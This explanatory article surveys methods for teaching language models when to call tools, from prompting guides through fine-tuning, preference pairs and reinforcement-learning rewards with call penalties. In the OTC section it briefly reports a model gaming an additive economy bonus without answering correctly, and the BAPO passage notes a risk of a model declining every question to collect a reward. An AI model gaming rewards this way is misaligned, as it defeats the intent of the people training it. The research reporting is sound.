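Developers who don't train their own models mostly control tool use through instructions. In a 2025 guide to o3 and o4-mini, models it has since replaced, OpenAI recommended listing the cases in which the model should and shouldn't call a tool. A shop's assistant, for example, should use its tools to cancel an order but not to answer "What's your return policy?" OpenAI also suggested telling the model to always use a code interpreter for maths, reasoning that tools may be more reliable. If a model behaves like those Zeng and colleagues tested, that rule would add calls on easy problems, where Python tended to lower accuracy.

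The same guide advised against asking reasoning models to reason more before each call, because they already reason internally and the request may hurt performance. The Llama models in When2Tool also did badly when told to reason first, but they are not reasoning models, and they failed because they never wrote the call.

Newer models may need less encouragement to call tools. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that instructions written to make earlier models call tools more often can make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 call them too often. It recommends replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when" with "Use this tool when". For Opus 4.6, it says that "If in doubt, use [tool]" causes excess calls. If the model still does too much, developers can lower its effort setting, which controls how much it thinks.

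Lower effort can also cause under-calling. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, that model is less likely than its predecessor to search at the low effort setting and more likely to answer from memory. Anthropic suggests raising the effort for the affected turns, or telling the model to search for names from fast-moving fields even when it recognises them. The suggested wording includes "familiarity is not a reason to skip the search". A model that knows something about the subject may otherwise give an out-of-date answer, as the library assistant might for the closing time.

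OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* deals more with initiative. GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask the user for clarification, so OpenAI supplies instructions for it to go ahead with reversible and read-only work without asking permission. When programming, the model tends to test more than a small change requires, so OpenAI suggests instructing it to repeat tests only when new changes, failures or unresolved concerns justify it.

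Neither company's guides include anything like Probe&Prefill, and developers can't use it with Anthropic's current models. It requires access to the model's hidden state, which developers have only for models they run themselves. It also requires writing the opening words of the model's reply, and Anthropic's service has rejected requests that do this since Claude 4.6.

Both companies' guides recommend naming the cases that call for a tool. The wordings in When2Tool instead pushed the model towards or away from tools on every task, so they don't show how well that advice works. The library, for example, could tell its assistant to look up the opening hours whenever a visitor asks for them, and to answer general questions about libraries directly. With such a rule, the model doesn't have to estimate its own knowledge, but the rule covers only the questions the developer thought of.

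## Learning from example dialogues and from ranked responses

Fine-tuning can cover more cases than a written rule, because a model tends to treat a new message like the training messages it resembles. But when Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on examples matched to its ability, it still called tools as often as before. Other researchers have had more success by training on different examples, or on pairs of responses to the same message with one marked as better.

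### How the mix of examples sets a default

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to reduce a loss. Each example reply adds to this loss the sum of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. The first token of a turn either opens a tool call or begins a prose reply, so the model learns whether to call mostly from that token. The later tokens mostly teach it which tool to use, what to put in the call and how to word an answer.

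Let q be the probability that the model opens a turn with a call, and m the share of example turns that do. If nothing in the messages lets the model tell the two kinds of turn apart, the average loss at the opening is

−m log q − (1 − m) log(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = m. With calls in 80 of every 100 example turns, the model settles at a probability of 0.8. If the software always takes the most probable token, the model then calls a tool every time, so an 80% share in training becomes a call rate of 100%.

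Real messages differ, and a model can learn a high probability of calling a tool for questions about closing times and a low one for questions about the Dewey system. The overall mix of examples with and without calls then matters most for messages unlike any in the examples, where it acts as a default.

Public training sets for tool use contain many calls and few turns in which the model has tools but doesn't use them. Ross and colleagues think this is why many models chose a tool call on When2Call, their multiple-choice test, when they should have asked a question or declined. To correct this, they paired tool descriptions at random with unrelated questions and added the pairs to the training set as examples without a call. Their small model improved on When2Call, but it then made too few calls on the Berkeley leaderboard questions that needed one. The best mix they found had two examples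 with a call for every one that asked or declined.

The best share of training examples with a tool call also depends on the penalty for each call. In *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the number of training examples fixed and varied the share that contained a call. They scored each model by its accuracy minus the penalty times its call rate. As the share grew, the score rose to a peak and then fell, and the peak came at a lower share when the penalty was larger.

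### Toolformer's filter

In both of these mixes, researchers decided which examples should contain a call. An early alternative was to use the model's own predictions to decide. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that is small by current standards.

1. Given a few handwritten examples, GPT-J inserts possible calls into ordinary web texts, at the points where it finds a call most probable.
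2. Software runs the calls. The tools are a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system.
3. A filter keeps a call only if its result makes the next few words of the text easier to predict.
4. GPT-J is then the model that trains on the texts with the surviving calls in them.

For step 3, let L(z) be the weighted sum of −log p over the next five tokens when the model has read z before the text. The weights are 1/3, 4/15, 1/5, 2/15 and 1/15, so the token straight after the call counts most. The filter keeps the call if

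min( L(nothing), L(call without its result) ) − L(call with its result) ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the researchers set separately for each tool.

In the text "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", a calculator call for 400 / 1400 just before "29" returns 0.29. Here are some invented probabilities for the token "29".

| What the model has read before the text | Probability of "29" | −log p |
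|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The call without its result | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| The call with its result | 0.90 | 0.11 |

If the other four tokens are equally probable in all three cases, they cancel out. The difference is then (3.22 − 0.11) / 3 = 1.04, so the call is kept at a threshold of 1 but not at a threshold of 2. The comparison includes the call without its result because the text of the call can help by itself, for instance by hinting that a percentage comes next, and that help shouldn't be attributed to the calculator.

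This difference measures a call's benefit by how much easier the call makes the text to predict. It usually picks out sensible calls. A question about the length of the Nile, placed just before the text gives that length, scored 2.08, while a calculator call that divided 85 patients by the 23 in "23%" scored −0.02. But a search prompted by the headline "Catch this fast train to success!" scored 0.92 even though it returned a passage about a rock band's single. The filter also ignores the computation a call requires, which Schick and colleagues list as a limitation.

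By default, the trained model called tools too rarely. Each training text had calls at only a few points, so an ordinary word was usually more probable than a call. The researchers therefore let the model start a call whenever the opening token was among its ten most probable, with at most one call per question. The table gives percentages for two sets of single prompts, one of unfinished statements of fact and one of questions.

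| The model calls when the opening token is | Statements: call rate | Statements: right | Questions: call rate | Questions: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never allowed | 0.0 | 34.9 | 0.0 | 18.9 |
| The most probable | 40.3 | 47.8 | 8.5 | 19.3 |
| Among the top 3 | 82.8 | 52.9 | 99.3 | 26.3 |
| Among the top 10 | 98.1 | 53.5 | 100.0 | 26.3 |

With the strictest setting, the model skipped calls on statements that were easier for it. It got 44.3% of those statements right, compared with 34.9% of all statements when it made no calls. With the top-ten setting, it was no longer selective in this way, but the extra calls still raised accuracy because a small model with little knowledge gains from nearly every lookup.

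### Two conversational systems from 2024

Toolformer completed texts rather than talking with users. In a conversation, no later text shows whether a lookup would have helped, so the labels must come from another source. Of two systems from 2024, one used human labels and the other used labels from a stronger model.

In *Adaptive Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Conversational Systems*, Wang, Sen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate gate, RAGate, without changing the model that writes the replies. RAGate reads the conversation so far and outputs yes or no. If the output is yes, software retrieves texts and adds them to the replying model's input. The training data were 5,324 conversations about tasks such as booking hotels and finding restaurants, in which people had marked the turns where outside knowledge would make the reply more natural and informative. They marked about 12% of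 turns, mostly near the start of a conversation. Wang and colleagues suggest that later turns gain less because the early ones have already supplied the information.

Asking a Llama 2 model whether a turn needed retrieval worked badly. Its best F1 was 0.12. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's yeses that people agreed with, and recall, the share of the turns people had marked as needing retrieval that the model found. A Llama 2 model fine-tuned on the labels reached 0.41, as did a much smaller classifier trained only for this task. The version of the fine-tuned Llama used for the replies below answered yes less often than the small classifier. Its precision was 68% and its recall 23%, compared with 32% and 55% for the classifier.

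The researchers then compared the replies on 4,964 test turns. BLEU measures how much a reply's words overlap with those of the reply in the data, and BERTScore measures how similar the two are in meaning. Confidence is the average score that the replying model, a version of GPT-2, gave to the least certain token of each reply.

| Turns with retrieved texts | Number of turns | BLEU | BERTScore | Confidence |
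|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.38 | 0.811 | 9.34 |
| Fine-tuned Llama gate | 230 | 10.45 | 0.814 | 9.34 |
| Small classifier | 787 | 12.14 | 0.819 | 9.31 |
| Random choice | 787 | 10.01 | 0.813 | 9.19 |
| Marked by people | 631 | 11.66 | 0.818 | 9.26 |
| All | 4,964 | 16.08 | 0.826 | 8.37 |

The small classifier chose much better than chance. With 16% of the retrievals, it achieved 41% of the possible gain in BLEU and 57% of the gain in BERTScore. Wang and colleagues call this comparable to always retrieving, which is generous, because always retrieving scored best on both measures. Retrieving less often did better only on confidence. The researchers cite earlier work linking low confidence to hallucination, but they did not check the replies for false claims.

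The fall in confidence also depended on what the software retrieved. When it used only the single most relevant text for each turn, always retrieving lowered confidence by 2.9% instead of 10.4%, and the gated versions had slightly higher confidence than the system without retrieval.

Roy, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Learning When to Retrieve, What to Rewrite, and How to Respond*, trained the model that writes the replies itself, using labels from GPT-4. Their system, SELF-multi-RAG, extends an earlier system built for single questions.

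1. GPT-4 labels a few hundred conversation turns. The labels cover whether to search, whether earlier results are enough, whether a retrieved passage is relevant, whether a reply follows from the passage, and how useful the reply is.
2. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, the critic, learns to imitate these labels.
3. The critic labels a larger set of conversations.
4. Another copy of Mistral trains on those conversations with the labels written into them as special tokens, so it learns to write the labels itself.

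After training, this second model begins each turn by writing one of three tokens, for "search", "don't search" or "keep using what is already here". If it chooses to search, it summarises the conversation and uses the summary as the query. It then drafts a reply from each passage, grades the drafts and replies with the one it graded highest. With the same search engine, the top five results included a relevant passage for 61% of the summaries, compared with 53% of queries made the usual way, by rewriting the last message as a standalone question.

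Roy and colleagues also trained a baseline on the same conversations condensed into single questions. The table compares the two models with the passages from earlier turns hidden and with them included in the conversation. QReCC consists of linked factual questions, while UltraChat and MT-Eval contain more general requests. None of the training data came from MT-Eval.

| Data | Trained on | Search rate, passages hidden (%) | BERTScore | Search rate, passages visible (%) | BERTScore |
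|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC | Single questions | 99 | 0.75 | 99 | 0.74 |
| | Conversations | 98 | 0.80 | 54 | 0.78 |
| UltraChat | Single questions | 56 | 0.75 | 67 | 0.73 |
| | Conversations | 62 | 0.78 | 37 | 0.75 |
| MT-Eval | Single questions | 60 | 0.72 | 69 | 0.70 |
| | Conversations | 58 | 0.74 | 40 | 0.73 |

The SELF-multi-RAG results are rare evidence from multi-turn conversations that training can teach a model to reuse earlier results. When the passages were already in the conversation, the baseline never searched less, and on two datasets it searched more. SELF-multi-RAG cut its searches by a third to a half, but its replies moved slightly further from the reference replies. This trade is worthwhile if avoiding a search matters more than losing a few hundredths of BERTScore, but it is hard to translate that loss into anything a user would notice.

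People rated SELF-multi-RAG's replies 4.20 out of 5 on the factual conversations, against 3.50 for the earlier system and 4.08 for plain Mistral, which never searched. The raters judged coherence, engagingness and ease of understanding, so the scores don't measure whether the replies were correct.

The labels are also less reliable than the results might suggest. On held-out conversations, the critic agreed with GPT-4 on 83% of the simple choices about searching, but on only 63% of the three-way choices. The critic's errors go into the training data, and the replying model learns them.

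### A few hundred good dialogues

Another approach is to skip the labels and train on whole dialogues that went well. Sui and colleagues did this with their emotional-support conversations, keeping 365 that had a quality score above 80 and in which the checker found no hallucination. People then filtered the set by hand. The dialogues came from several models and contained 423 tool results, a little over one per dialogue. The simulated user wanted practical help in 320 of them and mainly wanted understanding in only 45. Tools had made several models' conversations worse with users who mainly wanted understanding.

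They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on the dialogues from the first 60 of the 81 scenarios, then tested them on all 81, using the same measures as in their comparison of nine models.

| Model | Scenarios | Quality (0 to 100) | Replies with factual content (%) | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | All 81 | 77.8 | 52.0 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | All 81 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 9.7 |
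| | 60 familiar | 79.9 | 70.4 | 4.6 |
| | 21 new | 74.5 | 63.7 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | All 81 | 76.4 | 53.9 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | All 81 | 78.0 | 66.3 | 12.2 |
| | 60 familiar | 78.3 | 68.1 | 9.9 |
| | 21 new | 77.0 | 61.3 | 18.9 |

Quality rose slightly. Sui and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning lowered hallucination in familiar scenarios and raised it markedly in new ones. The table doesn't quite support that, because it gives no untrained score for the 21 new scenarios alone, and they may have been harder. If untrained Qwen3-8B had never hallucinated in the other 60, its overall rate of 7.2% would mean a rate of about 28% in these 21. That is implausible, so fine-tuning probably did some harm there, but how much is unknown.

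The training was also very light. If each dialogue counted as one example, one pass over the data in batches of 32 would have updated the model at most 12 times.

The clearest change is that both models now state facts in about two thirds of their replies, up from about half. Training on dialogues in which every stated fact had support teaches a model to state more facts, but it may not teach the model to look them up first. The loss on "there's a quiet park ten minutes from you" falls whether the model learns to check a map first or just to write sentences like that. The table doesn't include how often the fine-tuned models called tools, which would help show which of these they learned.

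### Training on ranked pairs

A good dialogue shows the model what to do but never what to avoid. In preference optimisation, each example has a message x, a preferred response w and a rejected response l. A common form is direct preference optimisation, which minimises

−log σ( β × [ log( π(w|x) / π₀(w|x) ) − log( π(l|x) / π₀(l|x) ) ] ).

Here π(w|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole preferred response, and π₀(w|x) is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it. The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. With β = 1, if training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. With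 a smaller β, the model must move further from its starting point before the loss levels off.

Only the ratio between the two responses matters. If both are correct and equally well written but only one calls a tool, the call is the main difference the training can act on.

Ross and colleagues could make such pairs easily because every question in their data came with four ready-made responses. They built the training set in the same way as the When2Call test but from a different collection of questions. The version for supervised fine-tuning has 6,000 questions, split equally among those where the model should call a tool, ask the user a question, or decline. The version for preference training has 10,500 questions. The model should call a tool for 4,500 of them, ask for 3,000 and decline for 3,000. For each question, the preferred response is the right one and the rejected response is a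 randomly chosen wrong one. To protect the models' skill at calling tools, the researchers added an equal number of pairs in which the preferred response is a correct call and the rejected one is a corrupted copy, for example with a required detail missing.

They used a variant called reward-aware preference optimisation on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In the table, the figures are percentages and "ordinary" means fine-tuning on public tool-use data alone.

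| Size | Training | Right move on When2Call | Chose a call with no tools available | Correct calls, Berkeley | No call when every tool is irrelevant, Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Ordinary | 47.8 | 16 | 57.9 | 41.1 |
| | Supervised, with new data | 67.8 | 4.3 | 51.7 | 67.5 |
| | Preference pairs | 69.1 | 1.9 | 54.0 | 77.4 |
| 8B | Ordinary | 49.1 | 19 | 62.2 | 36.3 |
| | Supervised, with new data | 68.2 | 7.0 | 57.5 | 61.0 |
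| | Preference pairs | 70.0 | 1.2 | 62.5 | 78.1 |

Most of the gain on When2Call came from the new data, whichever way the models were trained on it. On other measures, supervised fine-tuning made both models about 5 or 6 points worse at questions that needed a call. Preference training recovered all of that loss for the larger model and some of it for the smaller one, and made both models better at ignoring irrelevant tools.

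Some of this difference may come from the data rather than the method, since the preference set was larger, had a higher share of calls and included the spoiled ones. The When2Call figures somewhat understate the difference. When the models wrote their own replies and a judge model sorted them, the 4B model's F1 was 48.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 64.3 after preference training.

All of these are single messages. As in the test, a direct answer is never the right response, and it appears only as a rejected one. The model therefore learns from the pairs that answering from memory is a mistake when tools are present. Ross and colleagues mixed in general chat data to keep the models' other abilities, but nothing in the new data resembles the question about the Dewey system.

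### Pairs and labels at the knowledge boundary

Whether a model should answer directly depends on what it can do unaided, so some researchers measure that first. Zeng and colleagues did so on grade-school maths, with their usual 1,024 tries per problem. They then ranked correct solutions with at most one tool call above solutions to the same problem with many.

The effect varied greatly between the two trained models. ReTool-32B, which earlier training had taught to solve maths with code, made 82.8% fewer calls, and its accuracy rose by 3%. Qwen3-8B made 22.7% fewer calls, and its accuracy rose by 1%. ReTool-32B had far more calls to cut, since it had averaged about three per problem, even on problems it could nearly always solve without them.

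The table breaks the results down by test. The pairs came only from grade-school problems, and the two competition tests have just 30 questions each.

| Model | Grade-school problems: right (%) | Calls | 2024 competition: right (%) | Calls | 2025 competition: right (%) | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.1 | 2.2 | 43.3 | 1.9 | 26.7 | 1.2 |
| after preference pairs | 89.6 | 1.6 | 33.3 | 1.4 | 33.3 | 1.5 |
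| ReTool-32B | 87.3 | 2.5 | 50.0 | 3.1 | 36.7 | 3.1 |
| after preference pairs | 94.2 | 0.5 | 53.3 | 1.2 | 43.3 | 2.5 |

On problems like those in training, both models made fewer calls and got more answers right. On the competition problems, Qwen3-8B lost 10 points in one year's test and gained nearly 7 in the other. Each change amounts to only two or three questions, so these results are weak evidence. All of the pairs favour fewer calls, so they can't teach a model to call when it should.

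Xu and colleagues trained in both directions. They rank four outcomes from best to worst: a correct answer without the tool, a correct answer with it, a wrong answer without it, and a wrong answer with it. Despite this ranking, they use supervised fine-tuning rather than training on pairs of ranked responses. They estimate what a model knows in one of two ways.

- **Agreement.** The model answers the question many times, and the estimate is how far the answers agree. Nobody has to know the right answer.
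- **Correctness.** The model answers many times, and the estimate is the share of answers that match a reference.

Questions with an estimate above a cut-off get a direct answer as their training example, and those below it get a call. The penalty for one call is 0.2 for the calculator, 0.4 for the search engine and 0.6 for the larger reasoning model that serves as the tool for hard maths. The table shows the value for Llama 3.1 8B in points out of 100, with the call rate in brackets.

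| Training | Arithmetic: right (%) | Value | Trivia with search: right (%) | Value | Hard maths: right (%) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 63.0 | 63.0 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 51.4 | 51.4 |
| Always the tool | 99.0 (100%) | 79.0 | 95.8 (100%) | 55.8 | 96.2 (100%) | 36.2 |
| Untrained model's choice | 90.3 (75%) | 75.3 | 89.5 (78%) | 58.3 | 73.1 (50%) | 43.0 |
| Trained on agreement | 80.1 (31%) | 73.9 | 77.0 (25%) | 67.0 | 84.4 (52%) | 53.6 |
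| Trained on correctness | 96.7 (45%) | 87.7 | 91.1 (42%) | 74.2 | 93.1 (56%) | 59.8 |

The most informative results are on hard maths, where the model trained on correctness called the tool about as often as the untrained one (56% of the time against 50%) but got 20 percentage points more right. It must have chosen better which problems to use the tool for, unless the training also improved its own maths. The trained model called the tool less often on questions it was more likely to answer correctly without it, while the untrained model called it at nearly the same rate on all questions.

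Sun and colleagues got almost no such effect from supervised fine-tuning. They used at most 6,000 examples, spread across many kinds of task. Xu and colleagues used 10,000 examples for each kind of question and tested on questions of the same kinds, which probably made the boundary easier to learn.

Agreement did worse than correctness on all three tasks, because a model can be consistently wrong. A library model that has read an old web page will answer "six o'clock" every time, so under full agreement the closing time would be labeled as something it knows.

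Both estimates measure need and not benefit, which did little harm here because the tools nearly always produced a right answer.

Another version is trained to give a confidence score with each answer, so a developer can set the cut-off later and doesn't have to retrain the model whenever the cost changes. However, the model has to write an answer before the software can decide whether to call a tool. This version's value was slightly lower than the fixed version's for Llama and slightly higher for a Qwen model.

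### Building a pair for the library

Suppose the library's developer wants to stop the assistant from searching the catalogue when a visitor asks about the Dewey Decimal System. The numbers here are invented.

1. The developer puts the question into a realistic conversation, with the usual system prompt and both tool descriptions, because the model will see those in use.
2. The model answers 20 times without tools, and a librarian marks 19 answers right.
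3. The model answers 20 times after a forced catalogue search, and the librarian marks 18 right.
4. The estimated gain from a call is 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05. That is below any cost, so the direct answer should win.
5. The developer picks a right answer from each group, of similar length and tone, and marks the direct one as preferred.

Both answers in step 5 are deliberately correct. If the answer after the search were also wrong or rambling, the model could lower its loss by learning to avoid those faults without changing its search behavior.

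If every pair were like this one, the assistant would learn to call tools less often for all questions, including those about opening hours. So the developer also needs pairs for "When do you close today?" in which the preferred response looks up the hours and then answers, and the rejected one says "We close at six" without a lookup. A third kind of pair covers follow-ups. If the user asks "You said eight o'clock, right?" shortly after a lookup, "Yes, until eight today" should be preferred over a second lookup. If the user asks the same question two days later, the preference should be reversed.

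Questions near the boundary are harder to label. For the detective series, a search raises the chance of a right answer by only 0.10. With 20 tries of each kind, the estimated gain is typically off by about 0.15, which is more than the gain itself. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 180 tries of each kind. The developer can run more tries or leave such questions out. Leaving them out does little harm, since searching and not searching work almost equally well on them.

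### When the labels stop being true

The pair for the Dewey question is right for one model, and a developer who switches to a smaller model needs new labels. Of the 1,319 grade-school problems that Zeng and colleagues used, Qwen3-8B usually solved 1,274 unaided and Llama 3.2 3B usually solved 1,092. So at least 182 problems would be labeled "answer directly" for Qwen3-8B and "call" for Llama 3.2 3B.

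Fine-tuning can also change what a model is able to do, making labels based on its earlier abilities slightly out of date. With its tools switched off, Toolformer solved 14.8% of one set of maths word problems, compared with 7.5% for the original GPT-J. Schick and colleagues suspect that training on so many calculator calls and results had improved its arithmetic.

The correct answer can also change. If the visitor asks who runs the library, the model may name the right person in all 20 tries, and the pair would then teach it to answer from memory. When someone else takes over, the model will go on giving the old name, and the training will have made it less likely to check. Repeated tries can't reveal this problem, because they measure only whether the answer is right on the day of labelling. A developer can avoid it by never marking a direct answer as preferred when the fact could change,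 however reliable the model is today. Xu and colleagues left out tools such as a weather service for a related reason. A model can never know tomorrow's weather from its training, so there is no boundary to learn.

The habit may also fail to carry over to new kinds of conversation, though the evidence is mixed. SELF-multi-RAG kept its advantage on MT-Eval, which it wasn't trained on, with a human rating of 4.23 against 3.84 for the earlier system. The emotional-support models probably hallucinated more in scenarios they hadn't seen, and the maths pairs gave no clear result on harder problems. RAGate and the models of Xu and colleagues were tested only on the kinds of question they had trained on, so their results don't show whether the habit carries over.

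## Learning from rewards

Training on example dialogues or ranked pairs requires someone to decide beforehand which replies should contain a call, and those labels can go out of date when the model changes. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model on scores for its own attempts, so nobody has to label the calls. What the model learns about calling then depends on what the score measures.

### From scores to habits

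A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at answering the same message. Here is how that might work for "When do you close today?"

1. The model answers eight times. Four times it looks up the hours, and four times it answers from memory.
2. A program compares each answer with the true closing time and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose all four lookups and one of the guesses are right.
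3. The program calculates A = (r − r̄) / s for each attempt, where r is its reward, r̄ is the group's average and s is the group's standard deviation. Here r̄ is 0.625 and s is 0.48, so A is +0.77 for a right answer and −1.29 for a wrong one.
4. Training makes the tokens of attempts with a positive A more probable and those of attempts with a negative A less probable. It skips the text that the tool returned, because the model didn't write it.
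5. The adjusted model makes fresh attempts, and the process repeats over many questions.

A guess that happens to be right is reinforced as much as a lookup. But A averages +0.77 for lookups and −0.77 for guesses, so over many rounds the model learns to look up the hours.

If every attempt at a prompt gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trained two small Qwen models to call tools and found that only about one prompt in five produced attempts with different rewards.

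### Why rewarding only correct answers adds calls

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time without a tool and 92% of the time with it. If it calls the tool with probability q, its average reward is 0.90 + 0.02q. This is highest at q = 1, and the reward has no penalty for calls, so training pushes the model weakly but steadily towards calling the tool on every attempt. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, q settles at the share of examples that contain a call.

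Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each call pushes the model the other way, toward fewer calls. The table gives the average reward for this question and for a hard one, where the tool raises the chance of a right answer from 0.10 to 0.40.

| Question | No call | Call, no penalty | Call, penalty 0.05 | Call, penalty 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Hard | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

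With a penalty of 0.05, the model earns the highest expected reward by dropping the nearly useless call and keeping the valuable one. With a penalty of 0.35, it does best to drop both, which lowers its accuracy on the hard question from 40% to 10%. The rule p₁ − p₀ > c implies that any penalty c between 0.02 and 0.30 keeps only the valuable call.

### What happened in training

Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation by training Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters to solve competition maths with Python, first on example solutions and then with a reward based only on the final answer. On validation problems, the 7B model went from 2.2 rounds of calls per problem to 6.8. The paper's introduction gives the growth as 65%, but that figure matches a different comparison, in which four models trained with such rewards made 65% more calls on easy grade-school problems than six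 ordinary downloadable models.

To judge how many calls were excessive, the researchers sampled each model 1,024 times per problem before reinforcement learning. They recorded the largest number of calls in any correct attempt and averaged it over the problems to set a limit. All three models later exceeded this limit, but it may be too low, because a model that learns to solve harder problems may need more calls.

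More calls don't always mean overuse. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the average number of calls per attempt on Countdown, a number puzzle, from below one to about one, and accuracy rose too.

Zeng and colleagues then continued training with a balanced reward. A wrong answer scores −1, and a right one scores 1 minus 0.05 for each call. For the easy question above, a direct answer scores 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 on average, slightly more than the 0.92 × 0.95 − 0.08 = 0.794 for one call. The penalty for each call is small next to the two-point difference between a right and a wrong answer. Even after 16 calls, the most the model can make, a right answer scores 0.20.

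To find out when the model could do without calls, they sampled 32 attempts per question and treated a correct answer with the fewest calls as the ideal. The large group matters for a model that calls tools by habit, because training can favour a direct answer, one without calls, only if the group contains one. If the model calls a tool on 90% of its attempts, a group of eight contains no direct answer 43% of the time, compared with 3% for a group of 32.

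The table gives the percentage of right answers, with calls per problem in brackets.

| Model | Training | Grade-school problems | 2024 competition | 2025 competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before | 60.7 (1.5) | 10.4 (1.4) | 2.9 (1.5) |
| | Correctness only | 92.3 (2.2) | 40.0 (4.5) | 23.3 (8.6) |
| | Balanced | 92.4 (0.3) | 35.8 (2.3) | 24.2 (2.5) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Before | 91.4 (1.0) | 23.3 (1.4) | 15.0 (1.4) |
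| | Correctness only | 94.1 (0.5) | 56.9 (3.2) | 54.7 (4.1) |
| | Balanced | 94.9 (0.1) | 59.2 (1.5) | 53.3 (1.7) |

The balanced reward cut calls by 66.7% for the 7B model and by a reported 60.7% for the 32B model, compared with the reward for correctness only. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the 7B model and rose by less than a point for the 32B model. The 7B model's 4-point drop on the 2024 competition amounts to about one question out of 30. Accuracy on that competition ranged from 40% to 53% across three other training runs that differed only in group size and sampling randomness, so the drop could easily be chance.

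The table also gives evidence that rewarding only correctness does not always add tool calls. On grade-school problems, the 32B model made half as many calls after this training as before.

### Paying for correct answers per call

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC*, multiply the reward for a right answer by a factor that shrinks with extra calls. They assume that each question has an optimal number of calls for a given model, which is the smallest number that gets it a right answer. Let m be the number of calls in an attempt, n an estimate of that optimum, and c the limit on calls. The reward for their GRPO version is

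reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) × t,

where t = cos( πm / (2m + c) ) if n = 0, and t = sin( πm / (m + n) ) if n is larger.

With a limit of four searches, the factor t takes these values.

| Calls made | Model can answer without a call | Model needs one call |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

When the researchers added a bonus for making fewer tool calls to the reward for correctness, the model earned the bonus without getting the answer right. They therefore multiplied the two, so a wrong answer scores 0 however few calls the model makes.

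They compared this with Search-R1, which rewards only correct answers, on single questions with a search engine. They used both GRPO and PPO, an older method in which a second network estimates the expected reward. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference answer, with searches per question in brackets.

| Model | Method | Reward | Factual questions | Questions combining two facts |
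|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | PPO | Correctness only | 40.3 (1.74) | 27.9 (1.72) |
| | | Correctness × economy | 35.5 (1.01) | 26.0 (1.03) |
| | GRPO | Correctness only | 40.4 (1.43) | 31.2 (1.80) |
| | | Correctness × economy | 44.4 (1.01) | 36.5 (1.39) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | Correctness only | 44.9 (3.28) | 38.0 (3.74) |
| | | Correctness × economy | 44.6 (1.04) | 38.3 (1.46) |
| | GRPO | Correctness only | 39.9 (1.70) | 34.1 (2.11) |
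| | | Correctness × economy | 44.4 (0.99) | 36.6 (1.01) |

The 7B model made 68% fewer searches on factual questions after PPO training, and its accuracy hardly changed. But on 6.5% of the questions, the trained model was right where the original had been wrong, and the reverse happened on 6.9%.

Wang and colleagues also report tool productivity, the number of correct answers divided by the number of calls. This measure can rise while replies get worse. For the 3B model trained with PPO, productivity on factual questions rose by 51% while accuracy fell by almost 5 points.

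The trained models adjusted how often they searched to suit the question. On question sets not used in training, the 7B PPO model made about 1.1 searches on single-fact questions and 1.9 on questions that combine several facts. The 7B GRPO model made only 0.43 searches per trivia question and was slightly more accurate than its baseline. But on one set of questions that combine facts, it cut searches from 2.5 to 0.9 and lost 3 points of accuracy.

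### Rewards that depend on what the model knows

Other rewards change the penalty depending on whether the question lies within the model's knowledge. *SAAS* (2026) samples attempts with search off and with search on. When the answer is fully correct, it adds one of these terms to the reward, where N is the number of searches, N_min is the number needed to answer the question, and α is a constant.

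| Search is | Added to the reward |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary | −α × N |
| Needed | −α × max(0, N − N_min) |
| Of unclear value | 0 |

The library assistant would receive no penalty for its first lookup of today's hours, but it would receive a penalty of α for a second lookup or for any search about the Dewey system.

IKEA, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes, also scores wrong answers according to whether the model searched:

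- right answer: r₊ × (1 − searches / maximum searches)
- wrong answer without a search: 0
- wrong answer after a search: r₋

A small positive r₋ rewards a model for searching when it would be wrong from memory, which discourages under-calling. But it also rewards searching for things that nobody knows, such as the winner of a future World Cup. According to *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), IKEA also trains on a balanced mix of questions that the model can and can't answer alone.

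*BAPO* (2026) covers cases where the model should give up. If none of the sampled attempts at a question is right, an attempt that says "I don't know" earns a reward. The method sometimes switches this reward off to keep the model from earning it by declining every question.

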